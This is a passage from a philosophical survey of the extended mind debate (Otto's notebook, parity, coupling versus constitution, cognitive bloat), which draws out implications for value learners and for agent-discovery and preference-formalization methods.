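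Rupert also considers conversation. People keep track of what each of them has said over a long discussion, but someone who tried to do this on paper would keep the other person waiting while they flipped through pages. The objection is that these differences concern speed, learning and forgetting, which are what memory researchers study. They also seem to be unavoidable in the brain, whereas a notebook user could produce most of them only by effort. Rupert concludes that inner memory and outside records are different kinds of thing, and that psychology gains little by grouping them. A man who lives in a library "knows" everything in its books in some very general sense, but to explain which questions he answers correctly, and how quickly, a psychologist has to distinguish what he remembers from what he has to look up. Popple, in *The Write Kind of Memory*, similarly concludes that the example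 of Otto and Inga is not enough to show that the mind extends.

### The reply that only the role matters

Clark accepts that notebooks and brains work differently. He claims only that information from either source guides Otto's reasoning and behaviour in the same way once he has it. Suppose Otto saw a car accident. An experimenter might manipulate him into misremembering the colour of the car if he relied on his brain, but that trick would not work if he had written the colour down, although others might. In both cases he would answer questions and form further beliefs using what he retrieved, and Clark counts the information as a belief because it plays this role.

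Wheeler (2010), in *In Defense of Extended Functionalism*, imagines psychologists finding a woman who stores and recalls information perfectly well but shows no generation effect. They would be very interested in her but would not conclude that she had no memory. If she can have a memory without the generation effect, its absence cannot show that Otto's notebook is not a memory.

This reply works well against any single difference, but it doesn't address many differences taken together. Wadham compares it to insisting that a drumstick is a pen. If someone objects that a drumstick can't write or doesn't look like a pen, one can reply that a pen without ink can't write and that some pens don't look like pens either. The drumstick is still not a pen, because it lacks too many of a pen's features, even though no single one is decisive. Similarly, Otto's notebook lacks the generation effect and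 negative transfer, he has to use his eyes to consult it, and its contents get their meaning from the conventions of writing. Wadham claims only that defenders have not ruled out that these differences add up to a refutation.

Another question is who decides which role matters. Wadham notes that Clark relies on the everyday understanding of belief. But Rupert thinks this understanding counts against Otto's case, because Otto sees his entries, and people find it very odd to say "I saw my memory of last week's trip". Clark and Chalmers mention the Terminator, a film character whose memories appear before him as text, and say that these still seem to be memories. They add that their claim is about how people ought to use the word "belief", because a wider use would explain more. Their claim is therefore partly a proposal, and Rupert's examples are evidence that psychologists would have little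 use for it.

### How much the coarse role lets in

Sprevak argued that anyone who defines mental states by a coarse role has to accept a much more radical thesis than Clark and Chalmers intended. As Wheeler explains the argument, a functionalist should accept that Martians could have minds even if they learned at different speeds from humans and their pains faded differently, so the definition of a mental state must ignore such details. A Martian might be born with the ability to work out dates in the Mayan calendar 5,000 years ahead and never have cause to use it. The ability would still seem to be part of the Martian's mind. A person's desktop computer could contain a program that works in the same way and that its owner never runs. By the parity principle, the program would be part of the owner's mind. Sprevak finds this absurd and blames functionalism for it.

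Wheeler replies that Sprevak has assumed that whatever is in a Martian's head is part of its mind. If the program doesn't count as thinking when it runs on the desk, moving it into a head doesn't change that. But this reply also weakens the original argument, which asked readers to imagine an outside process in the head and judge whether it would then count as thinking. If being in the head doesn't show that a process is thinking, readers need some other way to judge.

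*Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* answers Sprevak differently. A theory can allow that Martians have mental states of their own kind and still require that human beliefs be connected in particular ways to consciousness and deliberate judgment. Records in a notebook may lack those connections. Functionalism would then not have to count the calendar program as part of a person's mind, but it might have to exclude Otto's notebook as well.

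*In Search of Clarity about Parity* (Wheeler 2011) interprets the principle as a demand for equal treatment under a common standard. Wheeler had earlier compared this to the equality of two citizens before the law, where the law sets the standard rather than either citizen. Similarly, we should first work out what thinking is without mentioning where it happens, and then see whether brains, notebooks or combinations of the two meet that standard. On this reading, Wheeler can accept all of Rupert's experimental findings and still deny that the brain's peculiarities are the test for thinking.

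Clark and Wheeler disagree about where this standard should come from. Clark would use ordinary judgment behind a "veil of metabolic ignorance", with people assessing a process without knowing whether it is biological. Wheeler thinks ordinary judgment already assumes that thought happens inside the skin, and wants a scientific theory instead, but does not supply one in that paper. Until someone does, the parity principle can show that being outside Otto's head is a bad reason to exclude the notebook, but not that the notebook meets the standard.

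### The same principle in reverse

Equal treatment could also reduce what counts as part of the mind. *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* proposes the rival parity principle that if we would readily deny that a process outside the head is thinking, the same process inside the head isn't thinking either. Most people would say that a sentence stored in a notebook is not a thought. By the rival principle, an address stored in Inga's brain isn't one either, and only what she is conscious of belongs to her mind. Both principles disregard whether a process is inside the skull, and both lead to surprising conclusions. The paper argues that choosing between them requires already having a view about whether minds extend, and that Clark and Chalmers therefore assume what they set out to prove.

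Gertler reaches a similar position by rejecting premise 2. On this view, standing beliefs, whether in a notebook or in the brain, are not mental in the sense that matters for what a self is. One reason is that the notebook affects what Otto does only through what he consciously thinks after reading it. If Twin Otto misread his entry as 53rd Street, he would walk the same way as Otto.

Gertler also imagines that Otto shares his notebook with a twin brother, Ingo, who trusts it as much as Otto does. If the entries are Otto's beliefs, they are Ingo's too, and the brothers have overlapping minds. This conflicts with the common idea that people have access to their own minds that nobody else has. Clark regards such access as an accident of how brains work. If a future machine let other people look into someone's memories, the memories would still be that person's.

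In another of Gertler's cases, a demon controls what Elsa consciously believes. It is always present, its messages reach her without effort, and she cannot help believing them. She once agreed to this because she thought the demon was good. The demon seems to meet all four trust-and-glue conditions. Yet when Elsa wonders whether something outside her is controlling her thoughts, it seems wrong to tell her that the demon is part of her mind.

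Gertler's view implies that a person is a series of conscious moments, which Clark and Chalmers call extreme. Gertler answers that these moments can still belong together because they have a common source, just as cars made in one factory belong together although the factory is not a car. A common source may be enough to determine which moments are Inga's, but Gertler's view still leaves most of what people ordinarily call her beliefs outside her mind.

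### What parity gives a value learner

The original parity principle places both Inga's memory and Otto's notebook inside their minds, and the rival principle places both outside. Either way, a note and a memory have the same standing, so a value learner that wants to treat them equally doesn't have to choose between the principles. But that standing is modest, because memories can be wrong. Inga may have the museum's address wrong, or remember opening hours that have since changed. As Clark says, people partly reconstruct what they recall, and their present mood and goals influence the result. An assistant ordering a taxi to the museum with a reliable map would not send Inga to 51st Street just because she remembered the museum being there, and it would have no better reason to send Twin Otto there because he had written that address down.

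Automatic endorsement does not give the entry more weight than this, because the condition describes how Otto himself treats his notebook. Clark observes that other people may trust it less, depending on what they think of Otto, and an assistant is in the same position as those people. Otto's trust is a good reason to predict that he will act on the entry, but the assistant needs some further reason to act on it.

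The same applies to a note about what to do, such as "cancel the gym". If the note has the same standing as Inga's memory of once deciding to leave her gym, an assistant should ask before acting on either.

Notes and memories can have equal standing and still go wrong in different ways, so a learner needs the experimental findings that Rupert uses against the thesis. Suppose Inga hears a list of ten restaurants and later mentions only the first two and the last. A learner that accounts for primacy and recency would not conclude that she disliked the other seven. If Otto has all ten in front of him and names the same three, the omissions are better evidence of what he likes. When a friend moves house, Inga may take a while to learn the new address because the old one interferes. Otto can learn it as soon as he writes it down, but if he never hears about the move, the old address will stay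 in his notebook, as clear as before.

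## The objection that close connection does not make a thing part of a mind

Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he is closely connected with it. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa say they think this connection is no reason to do so. They begin with a joke at Clark's expense, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to the mathematician.

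Two things are coupled when changes in one regularly go with changes in the other. Adams and Aizawa accuse supporters of the extended mind thesis of inferring that something is part of a mind merely because it is coupled to one. They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy, where "constitution" means being part of what makes up the mind. In one of their examples, a nerve is coupled to the muscle it controls, but it is not part of the muscle, and its release of a chemical signal is not part of the muscle's contraction. Aizawa (2010) repeats another of their examples, the metal strip inside a thermostat. The strip expands and contracts with the temperature of the room, but the expansion does not extend into the room.

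The examples show that coupling alone does not make one thing part of another. Clark and Chalmers never said it did, since their trust-and-glue conditions require a special kind of coupling. Adams and Aizawa think this special kind is not enough either. Someone could always have a rock to hand, use it often and trust it implicitly without it becoming part of their memory. This is a weaker example than the nerve, because a plain rock holds no information to look up or endorse. But anyone who thinks Otto's kind of coupling is enough still has to explain why.

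### Meaning that comes from convention

Adams and Aizawa say that if coupling does not make a thing part of a mind, something about the thing itself must. They propose that thinking always involves states with non-derived content, which is content that does not come from a convention. A white flag means surrender because people treat it that way, and a community could decide to use a yellow one instead. People cannot decide in the same way that the firing of certain neurons will mean surrender, partly because nobody knows which neurons carry a given thought. Philosophers disagree about how brain states get their meaning, but Adams and Aizawa expect the answer to be some natural relation between the brain and the world. The words "53rd Street" in Otto's notebook get their meaning from convention, as the flag does.

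Clark's counterexample was that people sometimes solve problems about sets by imagining overlapping circles, in which the overlap stands for whatever belongs to both sets. This is clearly thinking, even though convention gives the overlap its meaning. Adams and Aizawa reply that convention gives meaning to the circles on paper but not to the image in the head. Nobody would have mental images of cars if cars had never been invented, but no convention makes those images represent cars. In their view, the convention about circles similarly helps explain how people came to have the mental image, but doesn't give the image its meaning.

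Adams and Aizawa also propose that thinking consists of particular kinds of process, which psychologists have found only in brains. DVD players, digital cameras and radios all process information, but in different ways from the brain and from one another, and a science of brains together with tools would have to cover them all. Clark thought such a science might find surprising regularities, as complexity theory found similar mathematical patterns in city sizes, word frequencies and sandpile avalanches. Adams and Aizawa answer that a possible discovery is not evidence. The regularities would also have to be about thinking in particular, because physics already covers both brains and notebooks.

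They present all this as a claim about the actual world, and accept that thinking could extend outside the brain. They also concede that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive, meaning a case of thinking in the broad sense that includes perceiving and remembering.

### Which replies survive

In *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark answers the pencil joke with another, in which a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex thinks there is a spiral because it is coupled to the monkey. No single neuron thinks, but neurons are parts of a thinking system, so a part need not think for itself. Aizawa recognises a similar distinction in *The Ambiguity of "Constitution"* (2010). To say that something constitutes a cognitive process can mean that it is one part, perhaps among others, of what gives rise to the process. A neuron constitutes a cognitive process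 in this sense, and Clark claims only that the notebook does too.

This reply fully answers the joke. Clark adds that a thing's nature cannot be enough by itself either. Even if some things are by nature fit to be parts of minds, something has to determine whose mind each one belongs to, and it is hard to see what could do so except some kind of coupling. That is a good reason to think coupling is necessary, but Adams and Aizawa denied only that it is sufficient.

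Clark also argues that the notebook can meet a reasonable version of the demand for non-derived content. When Otto reads the address and sets off, the whole process includes many brain states whose meaning does not come from convention. Clark compares requiring the notebook itself to contain such content to requiring every part of a conscious being to be conscious. For the times when the notebook is shut, he imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of pages they have seen, which they can call up and read later. The pictures contain only conventional writing, yet Clark expects everyone to count them as part of the Martians' memory. But this argument relies on a judgment about something inside a head, and Wheeler points out that being inside a head does not make a process thinking. A reader who doubts that Otto's closed notebook contains a belief could equally doubt that an unread picture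 in a Martian's brain does.

The philosopher Richard Menary questions whether the source of a symbol's meaning matters. Adams and Aizawa allow that a written sentence and a brain state can have the same content and differ only in how they got it. They also have no agreed theory of how the brain state got its content, so they base the boundary of the mind on something they cannot yet explain. This criticism holds, but it weakens only their account of where the mind's boundary lies, not the original objection. Menary answers the objection itself by arguing that nobody should start with a finished mind and then attach a notebook to it. On his account, remembering is a single process that Otto's brain and notebook carry out together, so both are parts of it. Someone who holds the embedded view will describe the same events as reading followed by remembering, and Menary needs a further argument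 to rule that description out.

Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, denies that there is any fallacy. Two relations can be different even though one guarantees the other, just as being a square guarantees having four sides but is not the same thing. The nerve is not part of the muscle, but both are parts of a neuromuscular system, and scientists identify the parts of that system by looking at what is connected to what. Piredda thinks supporters of the extended mind propose to find the boundaries of minds in the same way, and that critics who object to this are simply rejecting the thesis.

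This clears Clark and Chalmers of a mistake in logic, but they still have a claim to defend. Piredda accepts that the coupling must be reliable, and that the person must produce something, such as a gesture or a written note, that feeds back into their own thinking. The process as a whole must also count as cognitive, and for this Piredda relies on Clark's suggestion that a cognitive process is one that supports intelligent behaviour. Otto's notebook meets all these requirements. Someone who holds the embedded view can agree and still ask why these are the right requirements.

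Don Ross and James Ladyman reject the question. Kersten (2016), in a commentary on *The Alleged Coupling-Constitution Fallacy and the Mature Sciences*, quotes their view that there is no general fact about what is and is not a cognitive system, and that scientists should draw boundaries wherever they best capture the phenomenon at hand. Ross and Ladyman also argue that mature sciences such as physics and economics do not use the distinction between causes and constituents.

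Kersten replies with the example of Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides toy vehicles around a board. A player could work out the solution in their head and then carry it out, or could keep moving the vehicles and looking at the result. Research suggests that people often do the second, and Kersten concludes that there is a fact about whether the system extends. But Rupert could accept that there is a fact about which method people use and still say that the player is thinking with the help of a board, so that fact does not settle whether the board is part of the thinking.

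Ross and Ladyman have a strong case about prediction, since a learner reaches the same probabilities for Twin Otto wherever it draws the boundary. Their advice is less useful for deciding whether an assistant may rewrite the notebook, because a boundary that makes a model efficient might have no bearing on what the assistant is allowed to do.

### Changing the part and changing the whole

Philosophers of science have looked for an experiment that could distinguish the parts of a system from things that merely affect it. Gillett, Whyte and colleagues (2022), in *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion*, recommend a test that the philosopher Carl Craver based on the practice of neuroscientists and that David Kaplan, a co-author of the paper, brought into the debate about extended minds. A thing passes the test if changing it changes what the whole system does, and setting the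 system to work changes the thing. Japyassú and Laland (2017), in *Extended spider cognition*, explain that, under this test, a web is part of a spider's cognitive system if altering the web alters, say, the spider's attention, and altering the spider's cognitive state alters the web.

Otto's notebook passes this test. If someone changes "53" to "51" in it, he walks to a different street, and if someone gives him a new address to remember, he writes it down there. A street sign fails because, although turning it round would send Otto the wrong way, nothing he remembers or forgets changes the sign.

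Gillett and colleagues illustrate the test with an experiment by Dana Ballard and others. People sat at a computer and used a mouse to copy a pattern of coloured blocks. They could have checked the pattern only about four times if they had relied on memory as much as possible, but they often looked at it once before picking up a block, apparently to get the colour, and again before putting the block down, to get the position. When the experimenters made them keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, they took about three times as long, although they could still see the pattern. Doing the task changed people's eye movements, and preventing those movements changed how they did the task, so the eye movements pass the test.

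The arm movements that drag the blocks also pass, as the philosopher Beate Krickel points out, and few people want to count those as thinking. Krickel suggests counting only what would pass no matter how the experimenters measured the ability. People could have described the pattern aloud without moving their arms, but they would still have had to look at it. The same rule excludes Otto's walking, because he could show that he remembers the address by saying it, but it keeps his notebook, which he would need either way.

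Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter identified a more serious flaw in the original form of the test. In a good experiment on whether one thing affects another, the experimenter changes the first in a way that could affect the second only through the first. But nobody can change a whole without directly changing some of its parts. If the notebook is part of Otto's remembering, then getting him to remember already includes getting him to open the notebook, so seeing it open is not evidence of a separate effect.

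Craver and others have since repaired the test by treating an ability as a link between an input and an output. For Otto, the input could be a question about where the museum is and the output his answer. The repaired test has three experiments:

1. Ask the question but hide the notebook, and see whether the answer changes or fails to come.
2. Show Otto the entry without asking anything, and see whether he gives the address.
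3. Ask the question in the normal way, and see whether he uses the notebook on the way to answering.

The notebook must also be doing the same kind of thing in all three. Otto would probably pass, with some prompting in the second.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the repaired test detects only causes. On its simplest reading, the test shows that the notebook is a link in the causal chain between question and answer, which nobody in this debate denies. They also point out that the test can show that something is a part, but never that it isn't. Removing one kidney may make no difference, because the other takes over, so the test's inventors had to allow that a real part can fail it. Such a test can never count against the extended mind thesis.

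Baumgartner and Casini prefer a definition on which a whole can't be changed separately from its parts. Roughly, a part belongs to a smallest possible set of things, all within the space and time that the phenomenon occupies, such that nothing can change the phenomenon without also changing something in the set. This definition can exclude things as well as include them, but applying it to Otto requires first saying where his belief about the museum is. If the belief is partly in the notebook, the entry belongs in the set, because someone could change the belief by changing the entry alone. If the belief is wholly in Otto's head, the notebook is outside the space the belief occupies and can't be one of its parts. The definition can identify the parts of a belief only once its location is known, and Clark and Rupert disagree about the location.

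### Boundaries in a statistical model

Statisticians have a precise notion of a boundary that does not refer to space. In a network of variables that influence one another, a set of variables is a Markov blanket for another variable if, once the values in the set are known, the rest of the network gives no further information about that variable.

Otto's trip can be written as a chain in which each item influences only the next:

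address he heard → notebook entry → what he sees on the page → what he has in mind → where he walks

The Markov blanket of what he has in mind consists of its two neighbours, what he sees and where he walks. In symbols:

P(mind | sees, walks, entry) = P(mind | sees, walks)

The notebook entry is outside this blanket because it affects Otto's mind only through what he sees. But a wider blanket, consisting of the address he heard and where he walks, is also correct. It surrounds the entry, the sight of the page and what he has in mind, so the notebook is inside it.

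Kirchhoff and Kiverstein use this idea in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*. They start from the common-sense thought that a mind meets the world in perception and action. According to *The Markov Blanketed Mind*, a post about their book, Chalmers saw this thought as the hardest challenge to the claim that consciousness extends, since whatever comes before perception or after action does not seem truly mental. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein restate it in terms of Markov blankets and conclude that the mind has several nested boundaries, some of which include objects in the environment. Clark welcomes this conclusion in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, which argues that creatures like us have no unique or fixed boundary of this kind.

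Because there are several boundaries, someone has to choose which Markov blanket is the mind's before using it to decide whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind. Facchin argues that this makes it circular to use Markov blankets to settle whether the mind extends. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues similarly argue that a blanket found in a model is primarily a fact about the model. Markov blankets began as a tool for simplifying calculations, and treating one as a real boundary in the world, with Otto on one side, requires assumptions beyond the mathematics.

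The blankets are still useful to a value learner because they show what it needs to observe. If it can see which address Otto has just read, it can ignore the notebook when working out what he has in mind. But to predict where he will walk before he has looked up the address, it needs to know the notebook entry.

### Locating an agent by experiment

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, ask which parts of a physical system are agents, not which are parts of a mind. They define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

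Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. It finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it heads right and 0.30 if it heads left. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will head left. The researchers' algorithm uses changes like this to identify the mouse's direction as a decision.

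Another set of experiments can show what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to how slippery the ice was. So it cares about its position only as a means to getting the cheese.

A thermostat by itself is not an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

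Otto's notebook resembles the thermostat. If the museum moves to 51st Street, the notebook will go on listing 53rd until Otto hears about the move and corrects the entry. How the algorithm classifies the entry depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model includes Otto's act of writing, the writing is a decision and the entry is its result. If the modeller leaves the writing out, the entry itself seems to adjust to wherever the museum is, so the algorithm would label it a decision made by the same agent that decides where to walk. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision depends on the choice of variables, and their algorithm does not make that choice.

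Kenton and colleagues also report that their algorithm can fail when two agents have the same goal. In the formal set-up of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot tries to achieve whatever the human wants, and the algorithm wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues hope to correct this in later work. Until they do, the method would count an assistant that fully shared a person's goals as part of that person, although the two are separate agents.

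### Preferences without a boundary

Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, avoids choosing a boundary by giving every physical structure a chance of having preferences. The world in this proposal is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells whose states change step by step according to a fixed rule. Nothing in the rule mentions agents. A structure is any finite set of cells in a particular state, and Oesterheld uses Bayes' rule to estimate what each one wants:

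P(goal | structure) ∝ P(structure | goal) × P(goal)

The first term on the right is the probability that a roughly rational chooser with that goal would have picked this structure. The second term is higher for simpler goals. A goal becomes more probable if the structure serves it unusually well, but the evidence is weak if many other structures would serve it equally well. For instance, almost any object lets disorder increase, so an increase in disorder around an object is little reason to think that this is the object's goal. Oesterheld then measures how well each structure fares by averaging over all possible goals, weighted by these probabilities, and adds up the results for every structure that ever exists. Structures that seem to have no preferences should have little effect on the total, because the most probable goal for them ranks all outcomes equally.

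In such a world, nobody has to decide whether Otto ends at his skin, because the sum includes every structure, including his brain, Otto with his notebook, Otto with his left shoe, and the notebook alone. But these structures overlap, so unless something corrects for that, the sum could repeatedly count his wish to see the museum.

The notebook considered separately from Otto raises a different problem. Oesterheld deliberately treats what a structure wants as the goal of someone who might have chosen it. Someone would most likely choose a notebook full of useful addresses to help its owner get around, so on this account the notebook would seem to want Otto to reach the museum. But what the notebook is for is a fact about Otto's purposes, and it gives no sign that the notebook has purposes of its own.

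Twin Otto's notebook, which wrongly puts the museum on 51st Street, is a harder case for Oesterheld's formula. The formula assumes a roughly rational chooser, and such a chooser who wanted him to reach the museum would not have written 51st Street. The mistaken entry would therefore count as evidence against the purpose he wrote it for. The simplest value learners have the same difficulty with mistakes. Oesterheld presents the formula as a first step, and notes that no computer could calculate it and that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total.

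### Where being a part makes a difference

None of these methods shows whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind unless someone first decides what to include. How much this matters depends on the reason for asking.

A value learner can use Otto's notebook as evidence of his wishes without deciding whether the notebook is part of his mind, just as a doctor can predict a muscle's contraction from the activity of its nerve without believing that the nerve is part of the muscle.

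Whether something has the authority to represent a person's wishes does not depend on whether it is part of their mind. A signed will in a solicitor's safe has that authority, though nobody thinks it is part of the person's mind. A passing impulse is part of someone's mind on any view, but it lacks that authority.

Adams and Aizawa are right to look at the nature of the thing when the question is whose interests count. A monkey's neuron has no interests apart from the monkey's, but a waiter's own interests would count just as much even if the waiter's memory of a customer's favourite dishes were part of the customer's mind.

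Whether an entry in Otto's notebook should be protected from alteration may depend on whether it is part of his mind. If it is, anyone who rewrites it has changed his mind without persuading him of anything. But *Against Strong Ethical Parity* points out that people use the word "mind" sometimes for processes, such as remembering, and sometimes for other features of a thinking being, and that this affects which outside things could deserve the same moral treatment as the brain. If a mind is a set of processes, a closed notebook takes no part in it while Otto sleeps, and someone who rewrites an entry overnight interrupts none of his thinking. If a mind also includes standing beliefs, that person has altered one of them.

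Someone who holds the embedded view can condemn most tampering on other grounds. Sending Otto to the wrong street harms him, and the notebook is his property. The two views are more likely to disagree about a change that harms neither him nor anything he owns. Suppose Twin Otto keeps his addresses in an app, the company owns the stored records under its terms of service, and its assistant quietly corrects 51st Street to 53rd. He reaches the museum and has lost nothing. On the extended view, the assistant has still altered one of his beliefs without asking him. Someone who holds the embedded view would need another reason to object, such as Twin Otto's interest in finding his notes as he left them.

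## The worry that too much would count as the person

Twin Otto entered every address in his app himself. But his phone can also look up the population of almost any city, and he has never read most of what it can find. If the addresses are among his beliefs, supporters of the extended mind need to explain why the populations are not. Cognitive bloat is the worry that they can't, and that the thesis therefore counts far too much as part of the mind. Clark himself recognised this danger, and Smart (2017), in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, quotes his remark that there would be little value in crediting people with knowing the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* just because they had paid the instalments and found room for it in the garage.

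### From a notebook to Wikipedia

Ludwig (2014), in *Extended cognition and the explosion of knowledge*, imagines that Otto buys a phone. For a month he carries both the phone and the notebook. He finds that searching for "MoMA New York" on the phone gives him the address faster and more reliably than the notebook does, so he gets rid of the notebook. If he believed the museum was on 53rd Street while he had the notebook, it would be strange to say that he forgot this by switching to a better method.

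Ludwig's main example is Laura, who uses Wikipedia so habitually that she turns to it automatically when her memory fails. The argument has four steps:

1. Otto's notebook entries are among his standing beliefs because he regularly uses the notebook, can easily find what he needs in it and accepts what he reads.
2. Laura's phone meets the same conditions for simple facts on Wikipedia, such as birth dates and the coordinates of islands.
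3. Wikipedia contains millions of such facts.
4. So Laura has millions of standing beliefs, nearly all of them about things she has never read.

Critics of the extended mind find the conclusion absurd and reject the first step.

The second step applies only to facts that are easy to find. Laura would have to search a long article to learn that Charles Darwin became secretary of the Geological Society in 1838, but his birth date is in the first sentence. Smart objects that later edits or a different screen could change where the date appears. The objection has little force, because a voice assistant can give the date wherever it appears on the page. When Smart asked Apple's Siri when Darwin was born, it answered almost immediately.

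In 1998, Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail their conditions in several ways, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. That description now fits many more people. Smart replies to Clark's exclusion of Google that experiments are needed to find out how much people trust its results, and that people may be less careful online than they should be.

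### Facts that a person once accepted

The past-endorsement condition would exclude nearly everything Laura can look up, because she has never consciously accepted it. Ludwig shows that it also gives odd results. Suppose Laura also edits Wikipedia, adding large sets of figures that change hundreds of articles, and doesn't keep track of which ones. She has updated Tijuana's population but not Guadalajara's. The condition implies that she knows Tijuana's population but not Guadalajara's, although she remembers neither figure, would look both up in the same way and would trust them equally.

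Clark and Chalmers wanted outside things to count because of what they do now. Laura's past editing makes no difference to what either figure does now, so Ludwig thinks the condition conflicts with the idea it is supposed to protect. Ludwig also finds it hard to imagine any scientific use for a psychology in which Laura knows one figure but not the other.

Even with the condition, some bloat remains. Wikforss (2014), in *Extended Belief and Extended Knowledge*, discusses Lotte, who has downloaded a 37-volume history with a quick search function. If Lotte spent a year reading all the volumes and agreeing with every sentence, everything in them would meet the condition, however much she had since forgotten. The condition also excludes ordinary beliefs, such as that there are no bicycles on the moon, which most people believe but few have ever considered.

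*Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion* (2020) proposes replacing the past-endorsement condition with a test based on how people access their own mental states. People usually act on these states without asking whether the states are really theirs. But Ludwig describes Laura's use of Wikipedia as second nature, so it could pass this test too.

Past endorsement may still help with the separate question of authority. If Laura wrote "give more to the food bank" in her own notes, an assistant has some reason to treat the line as her wish, which it would not have if the words were only on a website she could have found.

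### Processes that belong to someone

Rowlands (2009), in *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, argues that the entries in a telephone directory are not part of anyone's mind because they do not belong to anyone in the right way. On this account, a process counts as thinking if it meets four conditions:

- It transforms information.
- Its function is to make new information available.
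- It does this by producing a representation in someone, such as a perception or a belief.
- It belongs to that person.

The example of a telescope shows why Rowlands needs the last condition. A telescope's mirrors turn one image into another so that an astronomer can see Saturn's rings. This process satisfies the other three conditions, but hardly anyone would count it as thinking.

Rowlands argues that a process can belong to a person even if it happens outside that person's body. Suppose surgeons rerouted part of a patient's digestive tract through someone else's body to use that person's enzymes. The digestion would still be the patient's, because it would break down food the patient had eaten and release energy into the patient's body. Similarly, Rowlands thinks a thought process belongs to the person whose psychological life it is integrated into. Rowlands does not explain this integration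 further, and argues only that people who think the mind is wholly in the head must explain it too.

Allen-Hermanson (2013), in *Superdupersizing the Mind*, finds two problems with Rowlands's suggestion that integration ultimately means integration into someone's conscious life. Being conscious is already a clear case of thinking, so using it to define thinking is circular. And if integration only requires that a person can become conscious of the information, the Yellow Pages would count as integrated. Ludwig adds that Laura's use of Wikipedia is as well integrated as Otto's use of his notebook. Rowlands makes a good case that ownership does not depend on location, but without a fuller account of integration, his ownership condition cannot distinguish Laura's phone from Otto's notebook.

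Clark has proposed that something can be part of a person's thinking only if evolution or design selected it for that purpose. Rain beating on a window may help a writer think, but it was not selected to do so, so it is not part of the writer's thinking. Gestures might count, if evolution favoured them because they help people think. Allen-Hermanson replies that human breathing seems to have adapted to the needs of speech, so if speech supports thought, parts of the lungs would belong to the mind.

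Clark's limit also excludes too much. Allen-Hermanson imagines an exact duplicate of Otto who comes into existence by chance, with a duplicate notebook. The duplicate would use the notebook to find the museum just as Otto does. But nobody designed or selected his notebook, so under Clark's limit it would not count as part of his mind. As with Laura's editing, the limit depends on a past event that makes no difference to what anyone does now.

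### Records that do not respond to news

Wikforss tries to prevent bloat by setting a stricter test for belief than the trust-and-glue conditions. In everyday explanations, a belief responds to evidence and combines directly with a person's other beliefs and desires, as Inga's belief about the address does. Otto, by contrast, first has to want to find out where the museum is, believe that his notebook contains the address, read the entry and trust it.

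Clark and Chalmers complain that such an explanation is needlessly complicated. Wikforss answers that the extra steps explain why Otto opens a notebook, which Inga does not do. Chalmers later acknowledged the difficulty, since the natural explanation for Otto opening the notebook is that he did not know where the museum was.

A notebook entry also stays the same when its owner learns something new. The museum once moved temporarily to Queens. When Inga hears this, she stops believing that it is on 53rd Street and that it is in Manhattan. When Otto hears it, his notebook still lists 53rd Street until he changes the entry, so on the extended view he would believe until then both that the museum is there and that it is not. Similarly, Lotte may be sure that the Battle of Hastings was in 1096 while her history book gives 1066, and she would then believe both dates. When people hold contradictory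 beliefs, distraction or self-deception usually explains why. Wikforss objects that the only reason to attribute these contradictions to Otto and Lotte is the extended view itself.

Wikforss takes a similar case from Daniel Weiskopf's *Patrolling the Mind's Boundaries* (2008). Waldo, whose memory is better than Otto's, writes down the museum's address. He later hears that the museum has been demolished and remembers this without writing it down, so his note does not change. Weiskopf accepts that a belief could in principle be outside the body, but thinks the conditions are much stricter than supporters of this view have claimed.

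This limit excludes Laura's millions of beliefs, but also Otto's belief about the museum. Wikforss accepts this, and allows only that a more sophisticated device might qualify one day. Smart thinks online systems that can reason about their data could provide some of the updating that notebooks lack. If so, a self-correcting encyclopedia would come closer to Wikforss's standard than Otto's notebook does, and it would contain far more. Pedersen and Bjerring, in *Extended Knowledge Overextended?*, criticise two recent attempts to contain bloat because they work only while computers remain outside us. Devices that joined seamlessly with our memory and perception could bring the problem back.

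### One page in many minds

Smart describes two people who use their phones to look up the museum on the same web page. If the page is part of what each believes, their minds overlap, and Smart calls them conjoined minds. Otto and his twin Ingo shared one notebook, but millions of people could share a popular page.

The computer that stores the page may also be on the other side of the world. Smart considers counting only things in direct contact with a person's body. To test this limit, he imagines that surgeons move someone's hippocampus, which is important for memory, to a jar on the other side of the planet and connect it to the rest of the brain over the Internet. If it works as before and still counts as part of the person's mind, distance alone cannot be a reason to exclude the web page.

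The more people can read a page, the less a value learner can infer about any one of them from their access to it. Anyone with a phone can look up the population of Guadalajara, so Laura's ability to do so doesn't distinguish her from other people. Her search history is more informative about her because it shows which facts she wanted to know.

Sharing is also a problem for the idea that parts of a mind deserve protection. If the Guadalajara page were part of the mind of everyone who relied on it, an editor who corrected the figure would change what they all believe without asking them. Hardly anyone thinks the editor needs their consent. Either the page is not part of their minds, or being part of a mind is not enough to protect something from being changed without consent. A similar problem would arise if many clients relied on one accountant's memory.

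### Ignorance mistaken for indifference

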